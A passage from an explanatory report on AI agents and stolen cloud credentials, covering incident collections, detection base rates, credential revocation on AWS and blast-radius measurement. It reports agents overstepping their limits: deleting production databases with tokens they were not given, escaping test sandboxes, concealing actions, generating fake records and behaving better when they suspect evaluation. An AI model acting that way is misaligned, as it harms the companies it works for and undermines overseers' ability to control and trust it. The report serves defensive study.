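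The token could also do far more than manage domains, and Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full control. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered his whole account because Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

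Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane on environments, but a token limited to one environment might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production, where it could presumably still have deleted the volume. The token needed only permission to edit domains. Abdelwahab mentions permissions that specific only for outside applications that connect through OAuth.

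The fourth cause was that the same request could reach the backups. Crane called them "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests a usable copy survived, but Crane could not get to it himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

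Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but no time to undo one requested by a program. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

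PocketOS could have moved the token, and Railway could have narrowed its permissions or delayed the deletion. Each of those measures would have worked whatever the model did. Crane had paid for what he considered the best model available and written rules for it, and he concluded that instructions to a model are only advice. He wants the systems that receive an agent's requests to enforce the limits instead.

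### Collections of cases

In July 2025, before PocketOS lost its database, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live production database during a freeze on changes, according to The Stack. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had been testing the agent, which also generated fake user records. In a later case recorded in the AI Incident Database, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory.

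The largest collection of cases comes from Cyera, a data-security company. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public reports from incident trackers, the press and online forums, dated September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

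The study's numbers are inconsistent. Its three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They count 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm in their text, but 69 and 10 in their chart. Deletion is the most common type of real-world damage on either count, at about half. They report that almost all the deletions involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without a confirmation step.

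Some of the cases are doubtful examples of agents doing damage. Halamish and Tokarev themselves link the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot to badly configured storage or access controls, an ordinary cloud mistake in a system that happened to include AI. Others rest on a single user's complaint. One user reported that Claude Code had created a Google Cloud project and billing setup without permission, but the exact trigger remained unclear.

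The study also attributes an outage of about 13 hours at AWS to an internal agent that deleted and recreated part of a production environment. Amazon has blamed access controls that a person had misconfigured, not AI. Both explanations could be right, since an agent can delete only what its permissions allow.

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents work unattended. Wider use of coding agents, or more interest in reporting their accidents, would produce the same increase. The study has no figure for how much work agents did, so it can't show whether the accident rate rose. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, and two months later it was promoting a product called Agent Guardian in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

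Other collections are much smaller. StackGen, which sells an operations platform, analysed almost 180,000 public records, according to Channel Dive. It attributed one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents to AI and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. The security company Adversa AI also lists nine, all involving coding agents, between June 2025 and July 2026. It attributes perhaps half of them to users having switched off approval prompts.

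*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, two from companies that asked not to be named, and 24 from public documents. Of the public ones, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, so the collection depends heavily on which developers publish their incidents.

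In 25 of METR's cases, the agent exceeded its task and did something to conceal it. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld more serious incidents.

| Collection | Cases | What counts as a case | Who compiled it |
|---|---|---|---|
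| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 | An autonomous AI system harmed a company's production systems, with no attacker | Cyera, which sells data security |
| StackGen, as reported by Channel Dive | At least 9 | An agent wiped data, deleted a database or destroyed a live system | StackGen, which sells an operations platform |
| Adversa AI | 9 | A coding agent destroyed data, with public documentation | Adversa AI, which sells AI security |
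| METR | 44 | An agent knowingly acted against its user's intention, in tests or in real use | METR, a research organisation |

Surveys suggest that agents exceed their authority far more often than they cause publicised disasters. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations in a survey commissioned by the AI security company Zenity. The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms and found that agents had reached data nobody had approved for them at about four in ten organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026).

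Most of these episodes probably did little visible harm, though companies have reasons to keep serious ones private. The conditions behind the PocketOS deletion are common. In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials into scripts or configuration files. Both surveys rely on what employees know and remember, and their sponsors sell products meant to address these problems.

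### Tests of agents exceeding their authority

Anthropic has tested whether its models use access they were not given. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Anthropic measured how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file.

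The rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The drop from the older Mythos models is far too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance.

The models may behave better when they recognise a test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a measure from Anthropic's separate behavioural audits. Investigators examined each model's internal activity and estimated how often it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The table shows these estimates beside the sandbox results.

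| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | no figure |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | no figure |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Test awareness doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about six times as often as Opus 5.5 despite having almost the same awareness score, though the comparison is rough because the two columns come from different tests. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can say how much higher than 3.1% the rate would be if the model believed the situation was real.

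### What the rates can predict

The sandbox results are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. They are a poor estimate of how often an agent will misuse access at work, because Anthropic built the scenarios around obstacles that most ordinary tasks don't contain. Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, but Anthropic reported that the improper actions it found through monitoring occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

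That second figure is a rate per completion, not per task. A completion is a single model response, and a long task can require hundreds of them. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic found that the model took these actions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, which fits the pattern at PocketOS.

Cybersecurity tests have produced more serious incidents. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed test to the internet.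 According to Cyera, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents running on two of its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

The models in the UK and Anthropic incidents had been asked to carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The figure of nine in 43 therefore doesn't indicate how often an agent sorting invoices would break into another company. The incidents do show that a written boundary, such as a statement that a test has no internet access, will not reliably contain an agent if no technical control enforces it.

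To estimate its own risk, a company would need to know how often its agents meet an obstacle they can pass only by using access they were not given. If its agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and one in 1,000 contains such an obstacle, then at Mythos 5's rate of 39% they would use that access about four times a day. At Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1%, they would do so about once every three days.

The one in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and a company would have to replace it with a figure from its own logs, which may not exist. A network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major outage that began when an agent kept using an expired credential. The administrator said tracing the cause took a long time because the company had almost no audit trail for its non-human accounts.

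## Why misuse of valid access is hard to detect and stop in time

A better audit trail would have shortened that search, but it might not have raised an alarm. Suppose a thief copies the credentials of the retailer's invoice program and uses them to read the invoices. If the retailer pays to log file reads, CloudTrail records the usual role performing its usual operation on the usual folder. The entry shows that AWS authorised the request, but not who sent it or why.

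A China-linked espionage group that Google tracks as UNC6201 copied virtual machines to get at stored passwords, then used valid credentials to pass as administrators and service accounts. According to Mandiant, intrusions using the group's backdoor went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days to save money, so they would have no record of how the group got in.

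In 45% of the cloud and SaaS intrusions that Mandiant handled in late 2025, attackers had stolen data but had not made an extortion demand by the time of the investigation, according to Google Cloud. Without a demand, victims have one less sign that something is wrong.

### The signals that remain

The invoice program runs on one machine, so a request that uses its credentials from any other address suggests theft. The address doesn't help if the attacker works from the expected place, as UNC6426 did by starting runs of the victim's own pipeline. Poor logging can also hide the source. In one of Mandiant's investigations, all cloud traffic from a compromised part of the victim's network appeared to come from a single address, so investigators could not tell which machines had sent it.

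A new type of request is often more revealing. The invoice program only reads files, so a request from its role to list the account's users would be odd. Thieves often need to explore before they steal, as the intruder at Cloudflare did for several days.

Copying large volumes of data can also expose a thief. Mandiant advises companies to flag unusual bulk operations and suspicious use of integration tokens, both of which occurred in the Drift thefts. But a patient thief can avoid volume alerts by copying a little each day.

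The creation of a powerful identity is a good signal because it is rare. A large company may handle millions of file reads a day but create only a handful of administrator roles, so a person can check each one. UNC6426's new administrator role and the second key that attackers created at the European Commission were both events of this kind.

A defender can also detect misuse by planting a decoy credential, a working key with no useful permissions, in a settings file or code repository where a thief would look. No legitimate program uses the key, so any attempt to use it deserves an immediate response. False alarms are rare, though a company's own scanner may cause one by testing the keys it finds. A decoy catches only a person or agent that looks for credentials and tries them. It might have exposed the agent at PocketOS, which searched unrelated files for a token, but it would miss a hijacked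 agent that used only its own role.

### Regular programs and irregular agents

These signals work best for service accounts, because most of these accounts do the same few things every day. A defender can record a few weeks of normal activity, called a baseline, and look for departures from it. People are harder to model because they travel, change jobs and work late.

Misuse is even harder to detect when the insider is an AI agent. The retailer's email agent may read three invoices one day and 300 the next, depending on what employees ask for. In the planted-email attack, it read invoices and sent a message, both part of its normal work, so a baseline of the types of request it makes would show nothing unusual.

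More detailed monitoring could help. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends baselines for AI tools too, along with monitoring for unusual prompts and data theft. The retailer could flag any email that sends an attachment to an address that has never appeared in its supplier records. But the agent also has legitimate reasons to email new suppliers, so this rule would produce false alarms, and the retailer would need a separate rule for each way the agent could do harm.

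### What a low false-alarm rate means in practice

If a company has 10,000 software identities that each make 1,000 requests a day, they make 10 million in all. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.01% of legitimate requests would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 167 hours, the daily work of about 21 people.

Now suppose an intruder makes 50 requests in a day and the detector catches every one. The chance that a given alert is real is the number of true alerts divided by all alerts:

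P(intrusion | alert) = 50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8%

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate, not the share of intrusions caught, limits how useful a detector can be. If the detector in the example caught only half of the intruder's requests, the chance that an alert was real would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. The table shows how much more that chance changes with the false-alarm rate.

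| False-alarm rate per request | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 83% |

These percentages apply only to days when an intruder is active. If the company has one 14-day intrusion in a year, it gets 700 true alerts and 365,000 false ones, so about one alert in 500 is real.

Grouping alerts by identity, as Mandiant recommends, makes misuse considerably easier to spot. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a legitimate identity would set off an alert about once every ten days, so one that set off 50 in a day would stand out. But false alarms also come in clusters. When a developer releases a new version of a program, every request it makes may look new. Grouping also does little to expose an intruder who makes only two requests a day.

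If the company also ran 100 agents and 1% of their requests looked unusual, the agents would cause as many false alerts as its other identities combined.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Waiting can spare a company needless work, but it also gives a real intruder more time. Without any policy, according to Mandiant, overwhelmed analysts stop taking alerts seriously or close them in bulk without examining them.

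### Two measures of speed

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them. Mandiant's median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, covers all the intrusions it investigated, not just those that misused valid access. It also depends on who raised the alarm:

| Who detected the intrusion | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 9 days |
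| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

Dwell time is shortest when attackers announce the intrusion themselves, so a short dwell time doesn't always mean that defenders detected it quickly. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

Survey answers are more optimistic. Greene reports that 68% of organisations detect identity attacks within 24 hours and 55% contain them in that time. But respondents can't time attacks they never noticed, and many of those they did notice were probably minor, whereas Mandiant sees cases serious enough to need outside investigators.

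The hand-off time applies only when one criminal group passes its access to another. Mandiant measures it from the first trace of the group that broke in to the first trace of the group that takes over. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs its partner's tools automatically instead of looking for a buyer.

*Key findings from the 2026 Public Sector M-Trends report and beyond* (Tomlinson and Valerio, 2026) uses the figure to argue that an infection can lead to an encrypted network before an analyst can open a ticket. That overstates the speed, because the damage does not start when a tool arrives. In one case, the hand-off took about 70 minutes, and the incoming group began working by hand 45 minutes after that. Tomlinson and Valerio work for Google, which sells automated detection.

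One company's experience suggests that a quick response can limit the damage from an intrusion. A ransomware group stole a large amount of the company's customer data and encrypted its systems. During the recovery, an employee's download let in a different group, but the security team removed the intruders within two hours of their arrival, before they could do serious harm. Mandiant credits the team's heightened vigilance after the first attack, which few companies could sustain all year.

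A thief with a working cloud key can act without handing access to another attacker. Cloudflare's intruder exported its support cases in about three minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A two-hour response would have been too slow at PocketOS, and also at Cloudflare unless the defender had noticed the intruder's preparations.

### Why revoking access takes time

Exposure continues after detection until the owner cuts off access, and disabling a stolen key may not be enough to do that. On AWS, a thief can use a user's key to request temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours. If the thief does this at 9 a.m. and the owner disables the key at noon, the temporary credentials could keep working until 9 p.m. the next day.

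AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. However, AWS checks permissions on every request, so the owner can make the credentials useless by denying them all permissions. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* and *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, also from AWS, describe several ways to do this for a role.

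| Action | What it stops | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the role everything | All use of the role, including by existing sessions | Every program that uses the role stops working |
| Deny sessions that began before a set time | All existing sessions | Legitimate programs need new credentials, and a thief who can still take on the role can get them too |
| Deny one source identity | Only the sessions that carry that name | Works only if the company recorded a source identity when the session began |

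Policy changes can need a few minutes to take effect. The owner also has to deny access explicitly, because a storage folder can have its own policy that lets a role in, and removing the role's permission would leave that policy in place.

Similar gaps affect people's accounts. AWS's *Revoke user access* warns that a disabled user who is still signed in to the AWS access portal can continue to take on new roles until an administrator removes the user's assignments. Mandiant found that in other online applications, stolen tokens often remain valid after the user logs out.

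The larger obstacle is that legitimate programs may depend on the same identity. If six programs share a service account, cutting it off stops all six. In ransomware cases, Mandiant reports, defenders often have to disconnect the system that handles all of the company's logins, causing an outage themselves. An analyst who cuts off access on mere suspicion is certain to interrupt work but may not be stopping a theft, since only one alert in 21 was real in the earlier example.

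Automatic revocation would be faster but would turn false alarms into outages. With 1,000 false alerts a day, it could cut off hundreds of legitimate programs. It is better suited to alerts about a decoy key or an unexpected administrator role. Even then, an attacker who learned the rule could trigger it deliberately to stop a company's systems.

### Whose action was it?

When an agent runs under an employee's login, a log entry in the employee's name could come from the employee's request, an agent's mistake, an agent following a planted instruction or a thief using the employee's session. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's own record of what it read and which tools it called. According to Greene, no more than 40% of organisations use any single control on agents, including audit trails.

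AWS's source identity can help identify an agent that has its own session, because it stays the same when one role assumes another, whereas the session name can change each time. But if the agent inherits the employee's session, its actions appear under the employee's name. Delegated tokens that name both the agent and the user would avoid this.

When an AI agent shares an employee's identity, the employee's baseline of normal activity becomes less useful because it mixes a person's working day with a program that may run all night. The company also can't cut off the agent's cloud access without locking out the employee.

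### How many organisations are watching

In a survey of 750 cybersecurity staff by SpyCloud (2026), 95% agreed that they had adequate visibility into the exposure of their non-human identities. Only 36% monitored that exposure, according to the company's announcement on CyberNewswire (2026). The 95% probably includes people who agreed only weakly, because elsewhere in the survey 66% of top executives and 50% of frontline staff believed their visibility was adequate.

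"Exposure" here seems to mean mainly credentials that have leaked or have too many permissions, so the 36% figure is weak evidence of how many companies would notice a stolen key in use.

Sophos' *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026), which covers logins of all kinds, found that only 24% of organisations continually watch for unusual login attempts and more than half check every three months or less often. Aamoth's *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) reports that the survey covered 5,000 organisations in 17 countries. A company that checks once a quarter would take about 45 days on average to find a suspicious login, if it found it at all.

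There is some evidence that visibility helps. SpyCloud's report found that 37% of organisations with identity incidents had insight into stolen session cookies, against 50% of those without incidents. Since 68% of all respondents had an incident, the incident rate was about 61% with this insight and 73% without it. The gap is modest, and companies that monitor cookies probably take other precautions too. Infosecurity Magazine misreported the figures as incident rates of 37% with the insight and 50% without it, which is impossible when the overall rate is 68%.

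### How far detection can replace limits

The amount a thief can copy depends on both the response and the permissions:

loss = min(B, v × t)

The amount of data a thief can take with a stolen credential depends on how much the credential can reach, how fast the thief copies it, and how long the owner takes to cut off access. Suppose the credential can read a million invoices and the thief copies 1,000 a minute. The thief would have them all in about 17 hours, so cutting off access after 24 hours would save nothing. Cutting it off within two hours would limit the loss to 120,000. If the credential could read only the latest 50,000 invoices, the thief could never take more than those, even if nobody noticed.

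Detection can make up for broad permissions only when a company can stop the misuse before it finishes. Few companies can count on doing that for a bulk export, and none can for a deletion that takes seconds.

Limiting access doesn't remove the need for detection. A spy with access to one folder can read each new document as it arrives, so the loss grows until someone notices. Detection is most valuable against this kind of slow, continuing theft.

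Tight permissions also make detection easier. If the invoice program's role can read only one folder, a thief who tries to read another is refused, which is unusual because the program normally reads only that folder. If the role can read everything, the attempt succeeds and looks like an ordinary read.

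## What blast radius is and how to measure it

In the loss formula, B is the blast radius of the stolen credential, counted in invoices. B is easy to work out for a program that can only read one folder, but harder for a principal that can take on other roles or create new ones, because it can reach more than its own list of permissions shows.

### From explosives to identities

The glossary entry *Blast Radius* (2024) gives the term's meaning in the explosives trade as the area around a device where a detonation can cause injury or damage. Engineers still use the term, although the Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends replacing it with "extent" or "affected components", partly because it comes from warfare and partly because people may mistranslate it.

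At AWS the term came to describe outages. Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020), in *Millions of Tiny Databases*, recall that AWS at first judged a system by the percentage of time it was available. Its engineers later also tried to reduce the number of customers each failure affected, which they called "blast radius reduction". One reason was an outage in April 2011, when a mistaken network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one AWS zone unavailable. The recovering servers all contacted the same central system, and the load disrupted storage requests across the region. AWS later gave each volume its own tiny database, so that one failing database affects few customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares this approach to a ship's bulkheads, the walls that confine flooding to one section.

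By 2020 the term also covered access. Microsoft (2020) told companies adopting zero trust to assume a breach and divide up access by network, user, device and application to "minimize blast radius". A post on DSHR's Blog (2021) used the term for login systems, which it called a favourite target for attackers. If a login system fails, everyone loses access, and if an attacker takes it over, the attacker gains everyone's access.

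### A definition

Researchers were measuring the blast radius of accounts before they used the name. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) drew a company's network as a graph, with arrows joining machines, accounts and groups of accounts. An arrow from one to another meant that whoever controlled the first could control the second. For example, arrows led from a machine to the account of anyone logged in to it, and from an account to the machines it could administer. An attacker who took over one point could then take over everything a path of arrows led to. Dunagan and colleagues called this spread from account to account an identity snowball attack.

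In a cloud, the points are principals and resources, such as data stores and machines, and the arrows are permissions. An arrow runs from a principal to a resource that it can read, change or delete. An arrow also runs from one principal to another if the first can act as the second, whether by taking on its role, altering it or creating it. The blast radius of a principal is then:

B = the sum of w(r) over every resource r that a path connects to the principal

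Here w(r) is a weight for how much harm misuse of resource r would cause. If every weight is 1, B is the number of resources within reach.

Some permissions let their holder add arrows, so the calculation needs several rounds. It starts with what the principal can reach now, adds every arrow the principal could create with the permissions found so far, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

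The result depends on what the graph includes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an AI agent's blast radius as everything the agent can cause to happen, "directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach". By that definition, the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file was part of its blast radius all along. A graph drawn only from the permissions PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have left the token out.

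### Why listed permissions understate reach

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that can pass permissions from one principal to another. They grouped these operations into 219 templates in five categories. Each template names two kinds of principal and the operations that connect them.

| Way to gain permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
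| Request | Attach a new policy to oneself | 15 |
| Delegation | Update a CloudFormation stack so that a program in it runs with a different role | 149 |
| Inheritance | Add a user to a group that has more permissions | 6 |
| Code execution | Replace the code of a program that runs with a stronger role | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

An administrator reviewing a role would probably notice the right to attach policies. Delegation, which makes up about two-thirds of the templates, is easier to miss because updating a stack looks like ordinary deployment work.

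Effective permissions are what a principal, such as a role, can actually do once every policy is applied. A role's own policies may omit some of its direct access, such as access granted by the policy of a storage folder, which AWS calls a bucket. Explicit denials and network conditions can also reduce what the role can do. According to *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), AWS does not store the combined result anywhere, so someone has to compute it.

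The gap matters in real attacks. SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for mapping attack paths, describes an intrusion by a ransomware group called Storm-0501. The group moved from one stolen credential to the next until it controlled the victim's Windows network. It then entered Microsoft Entra ID, which handles logins for Microsoft's cloud, by exploiting weaknesses in multifactor policies and in the accounts that sync the two systems. SpecterOps argues that access-management products could not have stopped the attack because they manage only explicitly granted permissions.

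### The argument for limiting damage

The formula for repeated attacks on an agent also applies to a company's identities. If each of n identities has an independent chance p of compromise in a year, the chance that attackers compromise at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 identities has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is about 98%. Halving each identity's risk to 1% lowers this only to 87%. To get below 10%, the company would have to cut each identity's risk to about one in 1,900. The average organisation in Sysdig's data has 41,605 service accounts, so even a yearly risk of one in 10,000 per account gives a 98% chance of at least one compromise.

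The 2% is an illustrative assumption, and the formula doesn't measure harm. If most of the 200 identities can read only one folder, a near-certain compromise may be a minor event. To estimate the harm, the company would multiply each identity's chance of compromise by its blast radius and add up the results:

expected yearly loss = p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … + pₙBₙ

Halving every p reduces this sum exactly as much as halving every B, so by this measure limiting damage is no better than preventing theft. However, a company has more control over the damage, because it sets the permissions itself and can inspect them. The chance of compromise depends on attackers, suppliers and employees' mistakes, and nobody knows it accurately. Limiting permissions also caps the worst case, which prevention cannot do. But doing so takes work and can break programs, so a company has reason to start with the identities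 that reach furthest.

### When compromises come together

The formula assumes that each compromise is independent. Brooker and colleagues explain why engineers distrust the same assumption about hardware. In one study they cite, a second disk was up to nine times as likely to fail within a week of a first failure, though the ratio fell below 1.5 as systems aged. Spare copies protect poorly against such bursts, though they work well when failures are isolated.

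Thieves often steal many credentials at once because companies store them together. Suppose the company keeps its 200 credentials in ten vaults of 20, and each vault has a 2% yearly chance of compromise. The chance of any compromise in a year falls from 98% to 18%, while the expected number of stolen credentials stays at four a year. But in any year with a compromise, the company would lose at least 20 credentials. If all 200 were in one vault, the yearly chance would be 2%, but a thief who got in would take them all.

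The Drift thefts followed this pattern, since one token store gave access to hundreds of companies. Google Cloud also reports several intrusions in late 2025 through stolen tokens for Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce. In another case, a criminal group used identities that had probably come from a compromised cloud backup service.

A company therefore also needs to know what several stolen identities could reach together. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) defines the blast radius of k compromised users as the number of data stores that at least one of them can access. Finding the worst k users is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays fast as the company grows. A faster shortcut is to pick the user who can access the most stores, then the one who adds the most new stores, and so on. The resulting blast radius is at least 63% of the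 true maximum.

### A worked example

Suppose the retailer has 40 data stores in one AWS account. Its deploy role can write to three of them and can also create roles. The deploy role's blast radius is all 40 stores, because it can create another role with administrator access, as UNC6426 did, and act through it. Counting only the stores listed in its permissions would give three.

If the retailer spreads the stores evenly over four accounts, a role created in one account has no access to the other three unless they grant it, so the blast radius falls to 10. If the retailer removes the deploy role's right to create roles, the blast radius falls to three, provided the deploy role has no other way to gain permissions.

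Splitting the stores reduces the worst-case loss but may not reduce the expected loss, because each of the four accounts needs its own deploy role, which gives attackers four roles to target instead of one.

| Arrangement | Deploy roles | Stores within reach of each | Expected stores exposed a year, at 2% per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, role creation allowed | 1 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Four accounts, role creation allowed | 4 | 10 | 0.8 |
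| One account, no role creation | 1 | 3 | 0.06 |

The split also works only if the four roles are hard to steal together. If one pipeline can request all of them, whoever controls the pipeline can reach all 40 stores again.

### What a count misses

Counting stores gives each one equal weight. If the three stores that the deploy role needs hold customers' payment details, the retailer might give each a weight of 10 and every other store a weight of 1. Removing the permission to create roles then cuts the weighted blast radius from 67 to 30, or by 55%, compared with 93% for the count.

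Weights can also reflect the type of access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions. These weights measure what an operation can alter, so copying a customer database scores less than correcting a line on a web page. Parkinson and colleagues therefore handle confidentiality separately. Weighting by reversibility can instead rank reading above writing, because a leak can't be undone, while a company with good backups can restore deleted data.

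A count also ignores speed, although an owner may have time to interrupt a long export but not a quick deletion.

A company's graph also doesn't show everything its identities can reach in other companies' systems. In the AWS environment that Goldberg and colleagues studied, five outside accounts could read stored data, one of them across 53 buckets. The environment's owner can see that those accounts have access, but not which people and programs can use them. The outside companies know their own staff and programs but may have lost track of the access, so neither side can draw the whole graph alone.

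Parisel (2025), in *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces*, measures distance instead of counting. Companies divide Azure, Microsoft's cloud, into subscriptions, which are similar to AWS accounts. They arrange these in a tree of management groups, for instance by region or business unit. For each pair of a principal's data permissions, Parisel finds the lowest point in the tree that contains both and takes its depth d below the top. The score for the pair is:

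i ÷ 2²ᵈ⁺¹

Here i is 2 if the principal can both read and write at the wider of the two levels, and 1 if it can do only one. The blast radius is the highest score for any pair. A principal that can read data in two subscriptions that meet only at the top of the tree scores 1/2, or 1 if it can also write. If the two subscriptions share a management group one level down, the scores are 1/8 and 1/4 respectively.

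This score flags identities that span parts of a company that should be separate, such as testing and production. But it doesn't measure differences in access within a subscription, so a role that can write to three stores in a subscription scores the same as one that can write to all 40. Only the widest pair counts, so access to two distant subscriptions can score as much as access to 50. The score includes permissions granted through groups, but not those a principal could gain by creating a role.

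### How well tools find the paths

Dunagan and colleagues tested their program on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An attacker who compromised almost any machine there could then compromise many others. They blamed individually reasonable decisions to grant extra privileges, whose combined effect nobody had the tools to see. The program suggested a few privileges to remove and learned from which ones an administrator accepted or rejected. After a few hours of an administrator's time, it had identified changes that would cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation. The result is from one organisation, and the graph included only logins from a short period, such as a week.

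Hu and Khurshid compared their own program, TAC, with three existing tools on AWS configurations that each contained a way to gain extra permissions. The table shows the share each tool missed.

| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public test cases | 2 real companies' cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |

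Pacu looks for 21 known patterns. PMapper follows only chains of users and roles that can act as one another, and it does not detect delegation. Both real cases included a path of at least five steps.

TAC's perfect score deserves some caution. Hu and Khurshid used a language model to write the synthetic cases, based on much of the same documentation and research as TAC's templates. They checked every case by hand, but a technique missing from those sources would be missing from both TAC and the test. Because every case contained a real path, the test couldn't show how often a tool raises a false alarm on a safe configuration. Their definition of the graph also leaves out explicit denials and network conditions, which can block a path. TAC covers only AWS, and it needs new templates as AWS adds services.

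Some companies won't show an outside auditor their full configuration, so Hu and Khurshid built a version of TAC that works from yes-or-no answers about individual permissions. With 100 answers, it missed 27% of the synthetic cases, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. It found both real cases within 60 answers.

Companies can also give an AI agent read-only access and ask it to investigate. Goldberg and colleagues tested this on a live AWS environment with 28 questions, such as which identities would give an attacker the widest reach. They pooled the findings of three systems, weighted them by importance and measured what share each had found. On the four questions about blast radius, Claude Code found 28% and OpenAI's Codex 29%, while a product that maps the environment in advance found 60%.

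Goldberg and colleagues work for Sola Security, which makes that product. The three systems ran on different models, and a path that all three missed would not have counted against any of them. The agents' mistakes are still informative. When asked which roles could read the storage buckets, Claude Code reported that no bucket policies existed, but it had sampled 40 of about 5,000 buckets and disclosed this only in a note below the answer. Sixty-five buckets had policies that granted read access to anyone, though other settings may have blocked some of that access.

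A random sample of 40 would miss all of those 65 by chance about 59% of the time. Estimating blast radius requires the complete set of policies, because one overlooked permission can connect a principal to everything.

### How much access goes unused

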